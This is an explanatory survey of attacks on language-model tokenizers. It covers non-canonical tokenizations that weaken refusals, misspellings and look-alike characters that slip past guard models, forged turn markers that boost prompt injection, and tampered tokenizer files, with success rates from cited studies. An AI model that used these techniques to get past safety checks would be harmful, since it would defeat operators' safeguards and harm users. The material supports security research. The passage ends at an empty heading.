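# Attacks on tokenization in content moderation, customer service, legal advice and medical triage

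## How a tokenizer turns text into numbers

An attack on tokenization is an input that exploits a language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number before the model processes it. Such an input can make a filter miss content it should catch, weaken a model's refusals, or make an outsider's text look like the system's own. Models used in content moderation, customer service, legal advice and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency) all process text from unvetted people, but the harm a failure causes depends on the setting.

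A tokenizer converts text into the numbers that a language model computes with. It splits the text into *tokens*, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character, or a byte, the small unit in which computers store text. Every tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens, its *vocabulary*, and each entry has a number, its *token identifier*. The model receives only a sequence of these identifiers and has no direct access to letters. Two texts that look alike on a screen can therefore reach the model as quite different numbers, and changing one letter in a word can change every identifier for that word.

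### From typed text to identifiers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, publishes a widely used tokenizing library. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the library first normalizes the text, then splits it into words, cuts the words into tokens, looks up the tokens' identifiers, and finally adds any extra tokens the model needs.

*Normalization* rewrites the text into a standard form. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows the é in "Café" to be stored either as one character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two versions look the same on screen, but a tokenizer receives different characters. Unicode defines four standard forms that remove such differences. NFC joins letter and accent into one character, NFD separates them, and NFKC and NFKD do the same while also replacing variants such as full-width letters with the ordinary ones.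 None of the four turns the Cyrillic letter а into the Latin a, although the two look the same. Hugging Face's *Components* lists these forms and lowercasing as common examples of normalization, and describes the step as optional. Two tokenizers may therefore start splitting from different versions of the same text. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) warns that even small choices in normalization can markedly change the resulting tokens. For example, a tokenizer may split "coöperate" inconsistently unless normalization first turns it into "cooperate".

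If the tokenizer only lowercases the text, the result is "the café is slower." The tokenizer then splits this into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, giving "the", "café", "is", "slower" and the full stop. Most tokenizers later build tokens only within these pieces, never across them. The splitting step does little for Chinese or Japanese, which put no spaces between words.

The tokenizer next splits words into tokens, a step called *subword tokenization*. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) worked with translation models that typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not properly handle any others. Splitting text into single letters would solve that problem but produce very long sequences. As a compromise, subword tokenization keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into smaller known parts.

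The tokenizer then looks up each piece of text in a table to get its number. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) lists the numbers for different ways of splitting "Hello World". In Kudo's vocabulary, where an underscore stands for a space, "_Hell", "o", "_world" becomes 13586, 137, 255, while "_H", "ello", "_world" becomes 320, 7363, 255. Only the last number is the same. Kudo writes that a translation model handles the two as completely different inputs, even though the text is identical.

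### Byte-pair encoding

Three methods of subword tokenization are in common use, and they can split the same word differently even when they share a vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, or BPE, began as a compression algorithm in 1994, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to text. In training, a program breaks a large body of text into characters, counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and adds that merge to the end of a list. It repeats the counting and joining until it reaches the number of merges the developer has chosen (Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 in one setting and 89,500 in another). This produces a vocabulary and an ordered list of merges.

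To process text, the tokenizer starts with single characters and applies whichever available merge comes first in the list. It repeats this until no merge applies. For example, an invented list might contain five merges in this order: s+l, l+o, lo+w, e+r, low+er.

| Merge | "lower" | "slower" |
|---|---|---|
| start | l, o, w, e, r | s, l, o, w, e, r |
| s+l | no such pair | sl, o, w, e, r |
| l+o | lo, w, e, r | no such pair |
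| lo+w | low, e, r | no such pair |
| e+r | low, er | sl, o, w, er |
| low+er | lower | no such pair |

The tokenizer encodes "lower" as one token, but adding an s at the front produces four tokens, [sl, o, w, er]. It merges s with l first, so it can no longer merge that l with o, and every later merge that needs "lo" or "low" also fails. Splitting a word that the model normally receives whole into several smaller tokens is usually called *fragmentation*.

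BPE applies merges in the order they appear in the merge list. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) incorrectly describes it as working from left to right. If the first two merges trade places, so that l+o comes before s+l, "slower" becomes [s, lower], even though the vocabulary is the same. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) gives the example of "topology" with the merges t+o, g+y, l+o, p+o, lo+gy. The g and y at the end of the word join before the l and o in the middle, which produces [to, po, logy]. An added letter disrupts a word's usual tokens when it forms a pair that comes earlier in the list than the merges those tokens depend on. This happens easily at the front of a word, but it can happen elsewhere too.

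As its designers intended, the method can split an unseen word into parts that a translation model can use. Sennrich and colleagues trained a toy tokenizer on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and it split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". But the procedure doesn't guarantee such sensible pieces. Merges follow frequency, so splitting "slower" into [sl, o, w, er] is just as legitimate.

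### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece is the tokenization method used by BERT, a Google language model whose descendants often serve as text classifiers. Like BPE, it builds its vocabulary by merging, but instead of the most frequent pair, it picks the merge that most improves a statistical model of the text. It needs no merge list to split a word. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and repeats this on what is left (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*).

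With the toy vocabulary from above (the six letters plus sl, lo, low, er and lower), WordPiece splits "slower" by repeatedly taking the longest match at the start of the remaining text. It first takes "sl", which leaves "ower". Only "o" matches there, then only "w" matches at the start of "wer", and the remaining "er" is a single token. The result is [sl, ##o, ##w, ##er], where ## marks a token that continues a word. BPE made the same cuts, but its result depended on the order of its merges. WordPiece has no merge order and works from left to right without revising earlier choices. It misses the shorter split [s, ##lower] because it takes "sl" instead of "s" at the first step.

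If WordPiece reaches a stretch of a word that no vocabulary entry matches, it discards the pieces it has already found and replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token. In an example by Song and colleagues, the vocabulary has matches for the a, b and c in "abcz" but none for a z in that position, so the tokenizer replaces all four characters with the unknown token.

Unigram, which Kudo introduced in the same 2018 paper, treats the cut as a question of probability. Each token has a probability, estimated from a body of text, and these add up to 1 over the vocabulary. The score of a split is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

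P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

The tokenizer picks the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. For example, take invented probabilities of 0.05 for "s", 0.001 for "sl", 0.06 for "o", 0.02 for "w", 0.03 for "er", 0.004 for "low" and 0.002 for "lower". These tokens can form "slower" in three ways. The product is 0.0001 for "s" + "lower", 0.000006 for "s" + "low" + "er", and 0.000000036 for "sl" + "o" + "w" + "er", so the tokenizer picks "s" + "lower".

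| Split | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|
| s, lower | 0.05 × 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| s, low, er | 0.05 × 0.004 × 0.03 | 0.000006 |
| sl, o, w, er | 0.001 × 0.06 × 0.02 × 0.03 | 0.000000036 |

Unigram chooses [s, lower]. Each additional token multiplies the score by another small fraction, so the method tends to favor fewer, larger tokens, wherever in the word they start. With these probabilities, it keeps "lower" whole after the s, whereas the other two methods split it. Unigram would choose differently if the probability of "sl" were high enough or that of "lower" were low enough.

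Unigram's training also runs in the opposite direction, starting with far more candidate tokens than the final vocabulary will hold. In each round, a program estimates the tokens' probabilities, calculates how much worse the model would fit the text without each one, and drops the least useful. Kudo gives the example of keeping the top 80 percent each time. The rounds continue until the vocabulary is small enough. Single characters are always kept, so any word made of known characters can be split in at least one way.

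Kudo compared translation quality with BPE and Unigram, using one split per sentence for both, and the scores were almost the same. Results like that may help explain why developers so often adopt an existing tokenizer without much thought, a habit Alqahtani and colleagues complain about.

### One text, many tokenizations

Each of the three methods returns just one of the possible splits of "slower". If every substring of a word is in the vocabulary, a word of n letters has 2^(n−1) possible splits, because each of the n − 1 gaps between letters can be either cut or left uncut. For example, "penguin" has seven letters and six gaps, so it has 64 splits, ranging from the whole word to seven single letters.

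Real vocabularies lack many substrings, so this is an upper limit. The limit for "slower" is 32 splits, but the toy vocabulary permits only nine. One can count them by working backward from the end of the word. There is one way to split "r" and two ways to split "er". There are still only two for "wer" and for "ower", because w and o have to stand alone. "lower" can begin with l, lo, low or lower, giving 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 splits. "slower" can begin with s, followed by any of the seven splits of "lower", or with sl, followed by either of the two splits of "ower", giving 7 + 2 = 9. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) represents the splits as a diagram in which each path from start to end is one split, which lets a computer count the splits of a long text without listing them. The number of splits still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

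Researchers call the split that a tokenizer produces the *canonical tokenization*. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the same text is a *non-canonical tokenization*. The canonical split needn't look natural. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, splits "penguin" into [p, enguin], although [peng, uin] uses tokens from the same vocabulary and spells the same word.

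*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally with an encoding function τ, which maps a text x to its canonical tokens, and a decoding function κ, which joins tokens back into text. Encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original text, so κ(τ(x)) = x for every x, but decoding tokens and then encoding the result may not return the original tokens. For example, [s, lower] decodes to "slower", which the toy BPE list in its original order encodes as [sl, o, w, er]. Many token sequences can decode to the same text, and the text alone does not show which one it came from.

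A person who types into a chat window can't produce a non-canonical tokenization, because they send text and the service's tokenizer splits it canonically. To give a model [peng, uin], someone has to supply the token identifiers directly. Ordinary training uses only canonical tokenizations, so a model has had little or no training on such sequences.

### Control tokens and the model's weights

Some vocabulary entries stand for no text. Among them are *control tokens*, which are reserved for marking turns, roles, tool calls and tool results. A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of identifiers, and control tokens separate the operator's instructions from the customer's question or a database's reply. A *chat template* specifies where they go. It places a marker before each message to open the turn and name the role, and another after the message to close the turn, then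 opens a final turn for the model to fill. During training the model learns to treat what follows the system marker as the operator's instructions, but in the sequence the markers are identifiers like any others. Hugging Face's library never splits these special tokens into smaller ones, and by default it omits them when it decodes identifiers into readable text, so a person reading a decoded transcript may not see them. This scheme assumes that only the template writes the markers, and attackers exploit that assumption by forging control tokens.

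A model works only with the tokenizer it was trained with. Each identifier selects a row in a large table inside the model, and that row holds the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. Training fills in these rows along with the rest of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it computes. In Kudo's vocabulary, row 255 would hold what a model has learned about "_world", but 255 might be a comma in another vocabulary. A model connected to the wrong tokenizer would therefore look up valid rows for the wrong tokens.

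Even adding tokens takes work, because each new identifier needs a new row in the model's embedding table, and that row starts out untrained. Alqahtani and colleagues list the usual ways to fill it: random numbers, the average of the rows for the token's parts, or word representations from elsewhere, often followed by some training of the new rows alone. They mention one project that extended Llama 2's tokenizer from 32,000 to 61,000 tokens for Arabic. An operator who finds that a tokenizer splits some words badly therefore can't quickly install a better one.

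### Where tokenizers sit in a deployed system

A working service usually contains several models. In a shop's customer-service assistant, for example, the software fetches passages that seem relevant to a customer's question from the shop's manuals and past tickets. A *guard model*, a classifier that checks text before or after another model or a person reads it, labels the input as acceptable or not. If the input passes, the chat template combines the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages and the question, and a tokenizer converts the combined text for the main model, called the *target*, which the guard protects. The target may call tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund, and the results come back as more text for it to process. An output check, often another classifier, may examine the answer before the customer receives it.

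Some operators run the guard over everything that enters, while others run it only over the customer's message, so retrieved documents and tool results reach the target without passing through the guard. On a discussion forum, the chain can consist of just a guard model and a human reader. The target is then a person, who reads the text without a tokenizer.

Each stage normally passes plain text to the next, and each model splits that text with its own tokenizer. The guard therefore judges one sequence of tokens while the target acts on another, which attackers can exploit. Guards are often small classifiers from the BERT family or its relatives, whose tokenization methods vary, whereas most large language models use BPE. Schulz and colleagues tested nine guard models for prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a model's input), spam and toxic language. The three from the RoBERTa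 family used BPE, the BERT and DistilBERT models used WordPiece, and the DeBERTa-v2 and XLM-RoBERTa models used Unigram. (They picked one model per method for each task, so the even split doesn't show how common each method is in practice.) In one of their sample sentences, a BPE guard split the harmless word "Revoked" into [Rev, oked] and a Unigram guard split it into [R, evoked], while a WordPiece guard lowercased it and kept it whole. Even if the guard and the target both use BPE, their tokens can differ, because BPE tokenizers trained on different text end up with different merge lists.

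## What counts as an attack on tokenization

Geh and colleagues use "adversarial tokenization" in the narrower of its two senses. In their attack, the text of a request stays exactly the same, but the attacker replaces its canonical tokenization with a different one. The model may then answer a request it would normally refuse. They distinguish this from earlier work on "adversarial tokens", in which a program searches for extra tokens to attach to a request, because those tokens change the text.

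Attacks in the narrow sense all change the same thing, but they can cause different failures. In *The Tokens Remember* (2026), the attacker tries to recover facts that were edited out of a model. Developers sometimes replace or remove a fact by editing the model's weights instead of retraining the whole model, and they use the canonical tokens to choose which weights to edit. Someone who asks about the fact in non-canonical tokens can sometimes get the old answer back. This attack does not involve a filter or a refusal.

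In the broad sense, an attack on tokenization is any input or file that exploits the tokenizer, whether or not the text changes. Recent overviews of language-model risks tend to use this meaning, though they classify the attacks differently. Alqahtani and colleagues list adversarial token sequences, prompt injection and look-alike letters together under the heading "A Hidden Attack Surface". Their position paper reports no new experiments, so it doesn't estimate how often such attacks work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attacks into eight stages of a model's life. They put tampering with tokenizers under packaging and supply chain, next to tampering with weights, but put changes to characters or word boundaries that get text past a guard model under prompting. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*,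 lists 41 risk patterns and places "Tokenizer Behavior Shaping" among the architectural ones, but puts ciphers and odd spellings in a separate class for obfuscation.

### The character-reading test

The wide meaning needs a limit, because everything a model reads goes through its tokenizer and almost any change to a text changes its tokens. One way to set the limit is to ask whether the attack would still work on a model that read single characters and had no reserved strings (pieces of text that a tokenizer converts into control tokens). If it would, the tokenizer isn't the weak point. Non-canonical tokenization clearly counts as an attack on tokenization, because the attacker has to choose among different ways to split the same text, and a character-reading model can split "penguin" only into seven letters.

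Researchers have built models fairly close to this imaginary one. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen small models with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data, but different tokenizers. One of the models read bytes. The researchers asked the models easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without typing errors, look-alike letters and other realistic changes. The byte-reading model held up substantially better than the standard subword models. But so did a model using TokenMonster, an unusual subword tokenizer that looks ahead and revises its cuts, so reading bytes can't be the only way to get that robustness.

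All fourteen models processed about 100 billion tokens. That was roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-reading model and 471 gigabytes for the one with the tokenizer of Gemma 2, an open Google model, so the byte-reading model's advantage didn't come from processing more text. The benchmark measures correct answers, though, and a model that answers questions about misspelled text well can still fail to refuse a misspelled request.

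*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes another design, which reads characters and combines them into words inside the network. Models of this design with up to 7 billion weights matched subword models on ordinary tasks and were significantly more robust to altered input. This also suggests that subword tokenizers cause part of the trouble with altered spelling.

### Hard cases

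The test gives mixed results for misspellings. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found that inserting spaces to split key words in harmful requests was 2.2 times as effective at weakening a model's refusal as Unicode changes that altered the tokens without splitting those words. This suggests that splitting key words is a large part of the cause.

But Li and colleagues also blame refusal training. They scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately broken-up prompts. A character-reading model with the same refusal training might therefore fail on such prompts too. To find out, researchers would have to give a character-reading model ordinary safety training and then misspell the requests, which none of these studies did.

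Attacks that use look-alike letters depend less on the tokenizer. A Cyrillic а and a Latin a are different characters, so a model that reads individual characters would also receive unfamiliar input, and a list of banned words, which uses no tokenizer, would miss the altered word. Altıntaş and colleagues found that all their models, including the one that reads bytes, struggled with special Unicode formatting such as circled letters. A tokenizer can make the problem worse by breaking the altered word into pieces, but the underlying weakness is that Unicode has many characters that people read as the same letter.

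A paraphrase falls outside the definition. It may change every token in a sentence, but a character-reading model would face the same new wording.

Encoded text, such as a request in a simple cipher, also doesn't count as an attack on tokenization. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes the problem as filters failing to recognize a threat that the model can still decode. A filter that read characters instead of tokens would also miss the threat if it had never learned the cipher. BPE does split encoded text into many short tokens, but this side effect helps defenders, because an unusual number of short tokens can reveal the encoding.

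An optimized suffix is an odd-looking string that a search program attaches to a request. The program builds the string from one model's vocabulary, so a particular suffix would probably have little effect on a model that reads characters. The method would probably still work, because a program could search over characters instead. It mostly exploits the model's weights, which is a reason not to count it as an attack on tokenization.

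Forged turn markers are the hardest case and the best measured. An attacker writes the text of a marker into a message, and an ordinary tokenizer converts it into the real control token. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) changed the tokenizer so that nothing in a message could produce a control token, which separated the effect of the marker's appearance from that of its identifier. Averaged over five models, an injected instruction succeeded 62.4 percent of the time without a marker, 92.8 percent with a marker that was only text, and 99.9 percent with the real control token. Most of the increase came from text that looked like the end of a turn, which could also work against a model without reserved strings.

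Forged tool results, by contrast, succeeded 33.1 percent of the time with the real identifiers and 7.4 percent without them on the two models whose templates have a role for tools, although nearly all of that drop came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B. The operator's instructions matter too. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, a forged turn on Llama-3.1-8B still succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with the identifier, but only 50 percent without it. So a forgery that depends on the tokenizer in one deployment can hardly depend on it at all in another.

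Editing a tokenizer file clearly counts as an attack on tokenization, because a model that reads characters has no merge list or vocabulary of word pieces to edit. But such a model would still need a table that turns characters into numbers, and an attacker could tamper with that table. Alqahtani and colleagues make the related argument that byte-level models relocate tokenizer design instead of removing it.

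The test also includes a case that is hardly an attack on a running service. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) is about what a published tokenizer reveals about the data behind it. The case passes the test because a model without a learned vocabulary would reveal nothing this way. But it doesn't meet the wide definition, because the attacker only reads the tokenizer and changes no input or file.

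### What the attacker can reach

Attackers differ in what they are able to change, and three levels of access cover most cases.

An attacker with *text only* access can write a message or plant text in something the service will later read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. Anyone who can post on a forum or write to a help desk has this access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat those who type prompts and those who plant documents as separate kinds of attacker, since they get past different defenses. The two are alike for tokenization, because the service splits the text canonically in both cases.

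An attacker who submits *token identifiers* can also choose how the text is split. This requires a service that accepts identifiers or a copy of the model on the attacker's own computer. The search that Geh and colleagues use also needs the model's probabilities for possible answers, and many companies restrict access to these. Someone with a private copy of an open model could usually retrain it to stop refusing, so the attack gives them little new power. The attack matters more when a company runs the model and accepts identifiers from outsiders.

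An attacker with access to the tokenizer's files can change how the system splits everyone's text. The attacker might work for the operator or publish a tampered copy of an open model. A developer can also introduce the problem unknowingly, because transplanting a tokenizer between models can carry a vocabulary entry controlled by an attacker into the new model (*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, 2026).

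*FragToken* (2026) describes an attack that requires access to the model's weights rather than its tokenizer files. A company hires a contractor to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job), and the contractor returns a model that writes its answers in more, smaller tokens. The tokenizer is unchanged and the visible text stays largely the same, but ordinary requests cost more to answer. The attack still counts under the test, because a model that wrote single characters would have no larger tokens to break up.

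### The main families

The families of attack also differ in what fails. Detection fails when a guard passes something it should flag, and refusal fails when a model answers a request it would normally decline. Separation of instructions from data fails when a model follows instructions in text that it should only process. A loss of availability makes a service slow, expensive or unusable. A loss of integrity means the system no longer behaves as its developer intended.

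| Family | What is changed | Access needed | What fails | Depends on the tokenizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-canonical tokenization | Only the tokens | Token identifiers | Refusal, detection | Yes |
| Small spelling changes | Letters or spaces | Text only | Detection, refusal | In part |
| Look-alike and invisible characters | Characters, with little or no visible difference | Text only | Detection, refusal | In part |
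| Forged control tokens | Text that imitates a marker | Text only | Separation of instructions from data | Varies with the marker and the prompt |
| Faulty tokens | The message, which includes a token the model rarely saw in training | Text only | Integrity | Yes |
| Inflated token counts | The model's weights | Fine-tuning, outside the three levels | Availability | Yes |
| Altered tokenizer files | Vocabulary or merge list | The tokenizer's files | Integrity | Yes |

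Real attacks can combine rows. A planted document might contain a forged marker and also use invisible characters to get past a guard.

### Four premises for a claim of danger

A successful attack in a laboratory doesn't by itself show that a deployed system is in danger. That claim needs four premises:

1. The attacker has the access that the attack requires.
2. The check fails, whether it is a guard model or the target's own refusal.
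3. The target still understands the input.
4. Harm follows, and nothing later in the system stops it.

A failed check counts here only if the trick caused the failure. Schwarz tested whether three commercial models would output a destructive database command with invisible characters inside it. Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced the disguised command exactly in 7 of 100 runs, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 never did. (Schwarz's summary table credits the 7 percent to DeepSeek, apparently by mistake.) But GPT-4o produced the plain command in all 100 runs and DeepSeek in 92, and none of the models ever refused. If the models don't refuse the plain command, the experiment is weak evidence that invisible characters defeat a refusal.

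Whether the target understands the input depends on how badly the attacker has damaged it. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of an extra s in "assembly", which leaves the rare token "sembly". Such misspellings reduced accuracy by only 1.78 percent on Qwen-3-8B and 0.98 percent on Qwen-3-32B. In a harsher test, Li and colleagues asked five models to complete 20 fragmented words, and the models got 30 to 60 percent right. On a forum, the target is a person, who can usually read past misspellings easily.

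A model that starts to comply with an altered request doesn't always produce a harmful response. Li and colleagues examined 167 responses to altered requests that had flipped the model's first token from refusal to compliance. Another model rated 48 percent of the responses as harmful, with a range of 29 to 65 percent across the models tested. A study that counts only the flips would therefore overstate the danger by about a factor of two, even before accounting for output filters.

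Once the attacker has access, the other three premises combine by multiplication:

share of attempts that do harm = m × u × h

Here m is the share of altered inputs that the guard misses, u is the share *of those missed inputs* that the target understands, and h is the share of those understood inputs that lead to harm nobody stops. Taking u from a separate experiment would be a mistake, because heavy distortion can make both the guard and the target fail. Suppose the guard misses 40 of 100 altered messages and the target understands 90 of the 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 36 messages that get past the guard and still make sense, but the true number is only 30 if the ten messages that the target can't understand are all among the 40 that the guard missed.

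## The same text under a different tokenization

How well a non-canonical tokenization gets a request past a model's refusal depends partly on how far it lies from the canonical one.

### Measuring the distance

Geh and colleagues measure the distance between two tokenizations of the same text by counting how many tokens you have to insert to turn one into the other. Deletions aren't counted. Changing [p, enguin] to [peng, uin] means deleting both old tokens and inserting two new ones, so the distance is 2. The distance from [p, enguin] to the word split into single letters is 6 rather than 7, because p is already a token.

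Because deletions are free, the measure depends on direction. Going from [low, er] to [lower] takes one insertion, and the reverse takes two. The paper's appendix also offers a shortcut that counts the cuts found in one tokenization but not the other. For the penguin pair, this gives 1 instead of 2, but both definitions rank a lightly altered text below a heavily altered one.

With the toy vocabulary, "slower" has nine tokenizations: the canonical [sl, o, w, er], five at distance 2 and three at distance 4. In longer texts, the number of tokenizations peaks at a distance of about half the number of characters, so few are close to the canonical one. A study that samples at random from the whole set will therefore mostly test tokenizations far from the canonical one.

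### How much meaning survives

To see how comprehension changes with distance, Geh and colleagues wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, five each of easy, medium and hard. One easy question is about the capital of France, and one hard question is about the region that element 117 is named after. They sampled 128 tokenizations of each question at each distance and tested them on three open models: Llama 3 (1 billion weights), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 (7 billion). They counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability, out of four, as its answer.

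Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance from the canonical tokenization grew, and tokenizations near the canonical one reduced it only slightly. The researchers kept the answer options in canonical tokens, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on what the models understood. Fifteen questions can show the shape of the curve, but they are too few to show how much accuracy a model would lose on real work.

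In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in a much larger test. They ran three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to answer requests) on 20 benchmarks, from general knowledge to school mathematics, and compared performance on canonical tokens, randomly chosen finer tokens and single characters.

| Model | Performance kept, random tokens | Performance kept, single characters |
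|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The paper's summary reports that models keep "up to 93.4%" of their performance, but only Qwen kept that much. OLMo lost over a quarter of its performance on average, and its accuracy on one set of easy science questions fell from 85.4 to 48.4 percent. The random tokenizations were also limited, because the researchers only cut canonical tokens into smaller ones. They could turn [p, enguin] into [p, en, guin] if the vocabulary allows it, but never into [peng, uin], because "peng" crosses the original token boundary.

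These benchmarks are mostly in English, and the models are less robust in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages on six tasks. With tokenizations drawn at random from all possible ones, performance fell by an average of 23.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Part of the gap between these figures and the English ones could come from the wider sampling. But both studies split text into single characters in the same way, and this lowered Llama's performance by 41.0 percent across the 27 languages, compared with 20.6 percent in Zheng's tests. The benchmarks still differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

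Longer inputs explain only a little of the loss. When Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task using only tokenizations within 5 percent of the canonical length, most of the gap remained, so moving the boundaries does damage even if the number of tokens stays about the same. The loss was larger in languages that a tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Qwen's canonical tokenization of Tamil, Bengali and several other languages is so close to single characters that there is hardly anything left to alter, so the researchers left these languages out of the main comparison.

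The loss is somewhat smaller in larger models. On a question-answering task, the relative loss was 14.6 percent for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and 10.8 percent for the one with 14 billion. This improvement is a safety concern because better comprehension removes one of the obstacles to an attack. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that researchers have shown the attack on refusals only in English, so nobody knows whether weaker comprehension in a language such as Basque makes the attack fail there.

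### Why refusal might fail first

Geh and colleagues try to explain why a model sometimes understands a harmful request but doesn't refuse it. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, spreads the meaning of a text over many of its tokenizations. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It shifts probability from harmful answers to refusals, but mostly for canonical tokens. The model can therefore still understand a request under some non-canonical tokenizations without refusing it.

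Pretraining can teach a model something about spelling even though the text arrives in canonical tokens, because related words often share no tokens. Zheng and colleagues mention that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole and cuts "dictionaries" into [diction, aries], so a model has to learn something about spelling to connect the two. Their own test supports this. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words given in non-canonical tokens, the pretrained-only version got 90.8 percent right, almost as many as the instruction-tuned version's 92.0 percent.

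A model can recognize words and still fail to answer a question, however. When Zheng and colleagues gave instructions in single characters to models that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, the models wrote near-gibberish, with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". At best, 32 percent of the words in their output were among the 10,000 most common in English. The ability to reply fluently appeared during instruction tuning and depended on the chat template, which keeps the request and the reply in separate turns. In a small model that the researchers trained themselves, leaving out the template cut the share of common words from 79 to 7 percent.

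Their explanation is that the models mistake unusual tokens for spelling errors. Given a misspelled word in normal tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual ones, both versions of Llama were about as accurate as guessing when picking out the misspelling (48.2 and 55.8 percent). A model that has only been pretrained continues in the style of the preceding text, including the errors it mistakenly sees there, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to write clean replies whatever the request looks like. The first part of the argument therefore needs correcting, because pretraining explains why the model recognizes the text, but an attacker also relies on instruction tuning to get a readable answer.

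The claim that safety training covers almost only canonical tokens is well supported, because developers store their examples as text and ordinary training software encodes it canonically. Li and colleagues searched public data and did not find even prompts broken up by spelling changes, which are easier to produce than noncanonical tokenizations.

The only regular source of other tokenizations is the model's own output. A model writes one token at a time and can pick tokens that the tokenizer would not have chosen for the same text. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on Llama 2 7B. When they decoded the model's output and encoded it again, fewer than 0.3 percent of tokens changed, but 33.6 percent of 200-token texts contained at least one change. (Even a rate of 0.2 percent per token would affect about a third of texts that long.) *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization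 Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) counted affected answers in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own output. The highest rates were 4.1 and 5.2 percent, for a small Qwen model solving school mathematics problems, which the paper calls the exception. A model trained on its own answers therefore sees some unusual tokenizations, but in its replies rather than in the requests it should refuse.

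The last step of this argument is weak. Instruction tuning also uses only canonical tokens, yet its effect carries over to other tokenizations, so canonical-only training can't fully explain why refusals don't. Geh and colleagues attribute the failure to the small amount of safety data, but they don't compare models trained on different amounts. Another possibility is that fluent replies depend on the markers between turns, which retokenizing the message leaves unchanged, while refusals depend on recognizing particular words, which retokenizing breaks up. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying the amount of safety data and the tokenization separately.

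Geh and colleagues suggest that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining. But if a modest round of instruction tuning can teach a behavior that persists under unusual tokenizations, similarly modest but better-designed safety training might be enough.

### Measured effects on refusals

Randomly chosen tokenizations can be enough to weaken refusals. Geh and colleagues took one request for malware, sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one, and generated 32 responses to each. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, a program that gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a relevant, useful answer. The canonical tokenization tended to score lowest. Llama 3's scores rose with distance and then fell, as one would expect if the model stops refusing before it stops understanding the request. OLMo 2's scores mostly kept rising. Because the experiment used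 a single request, it can't establish how common this pattern is.

They also ran a broader test on three collections of harmful requests, this time with tokenizations chosen to weaken the refusal. The largest collection, AdvBench, has 520 requests. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each response for harmfulness, and the figures below give the share that received the highest rating.

| Model | Canonical tokens | Selected tokens |
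|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.06% | 23.65% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.29% | 10.79% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.55% | 6.14% |

The text of the requests was identical in both columns, so the difference comes from the tokens. The size of the difference varies a lot between models. On a second collection of 100 requests, Gemma 2's rate rose only from 0.09 to 1.44 percent. Because the tokenizations were selected, these rates describe what a well-equipped attacker can achieve, not the effect of retokenizing a request at random.

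Changing the text often works better anyway. On AdvBench, a method that wraps the request in additional text reached 49.30 percent on Gemma 2, eight times the rate for retokenization. A method that puts the request into a fictional scene reached 24.29 percent on OLMo 2, more than twice the rate. Retokenization was the strongest single method only on Llama 3. An attacker who is free to choose would therefore have little reason to prefer it on the other two models, unless the exact wording mattered or the aim was to combine methods. (Combining did help in some cases. On OLMo 2, the wrapping method alone reached 18.49 percent and the combination 55.07 percent.)

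### Measured effects on guard models

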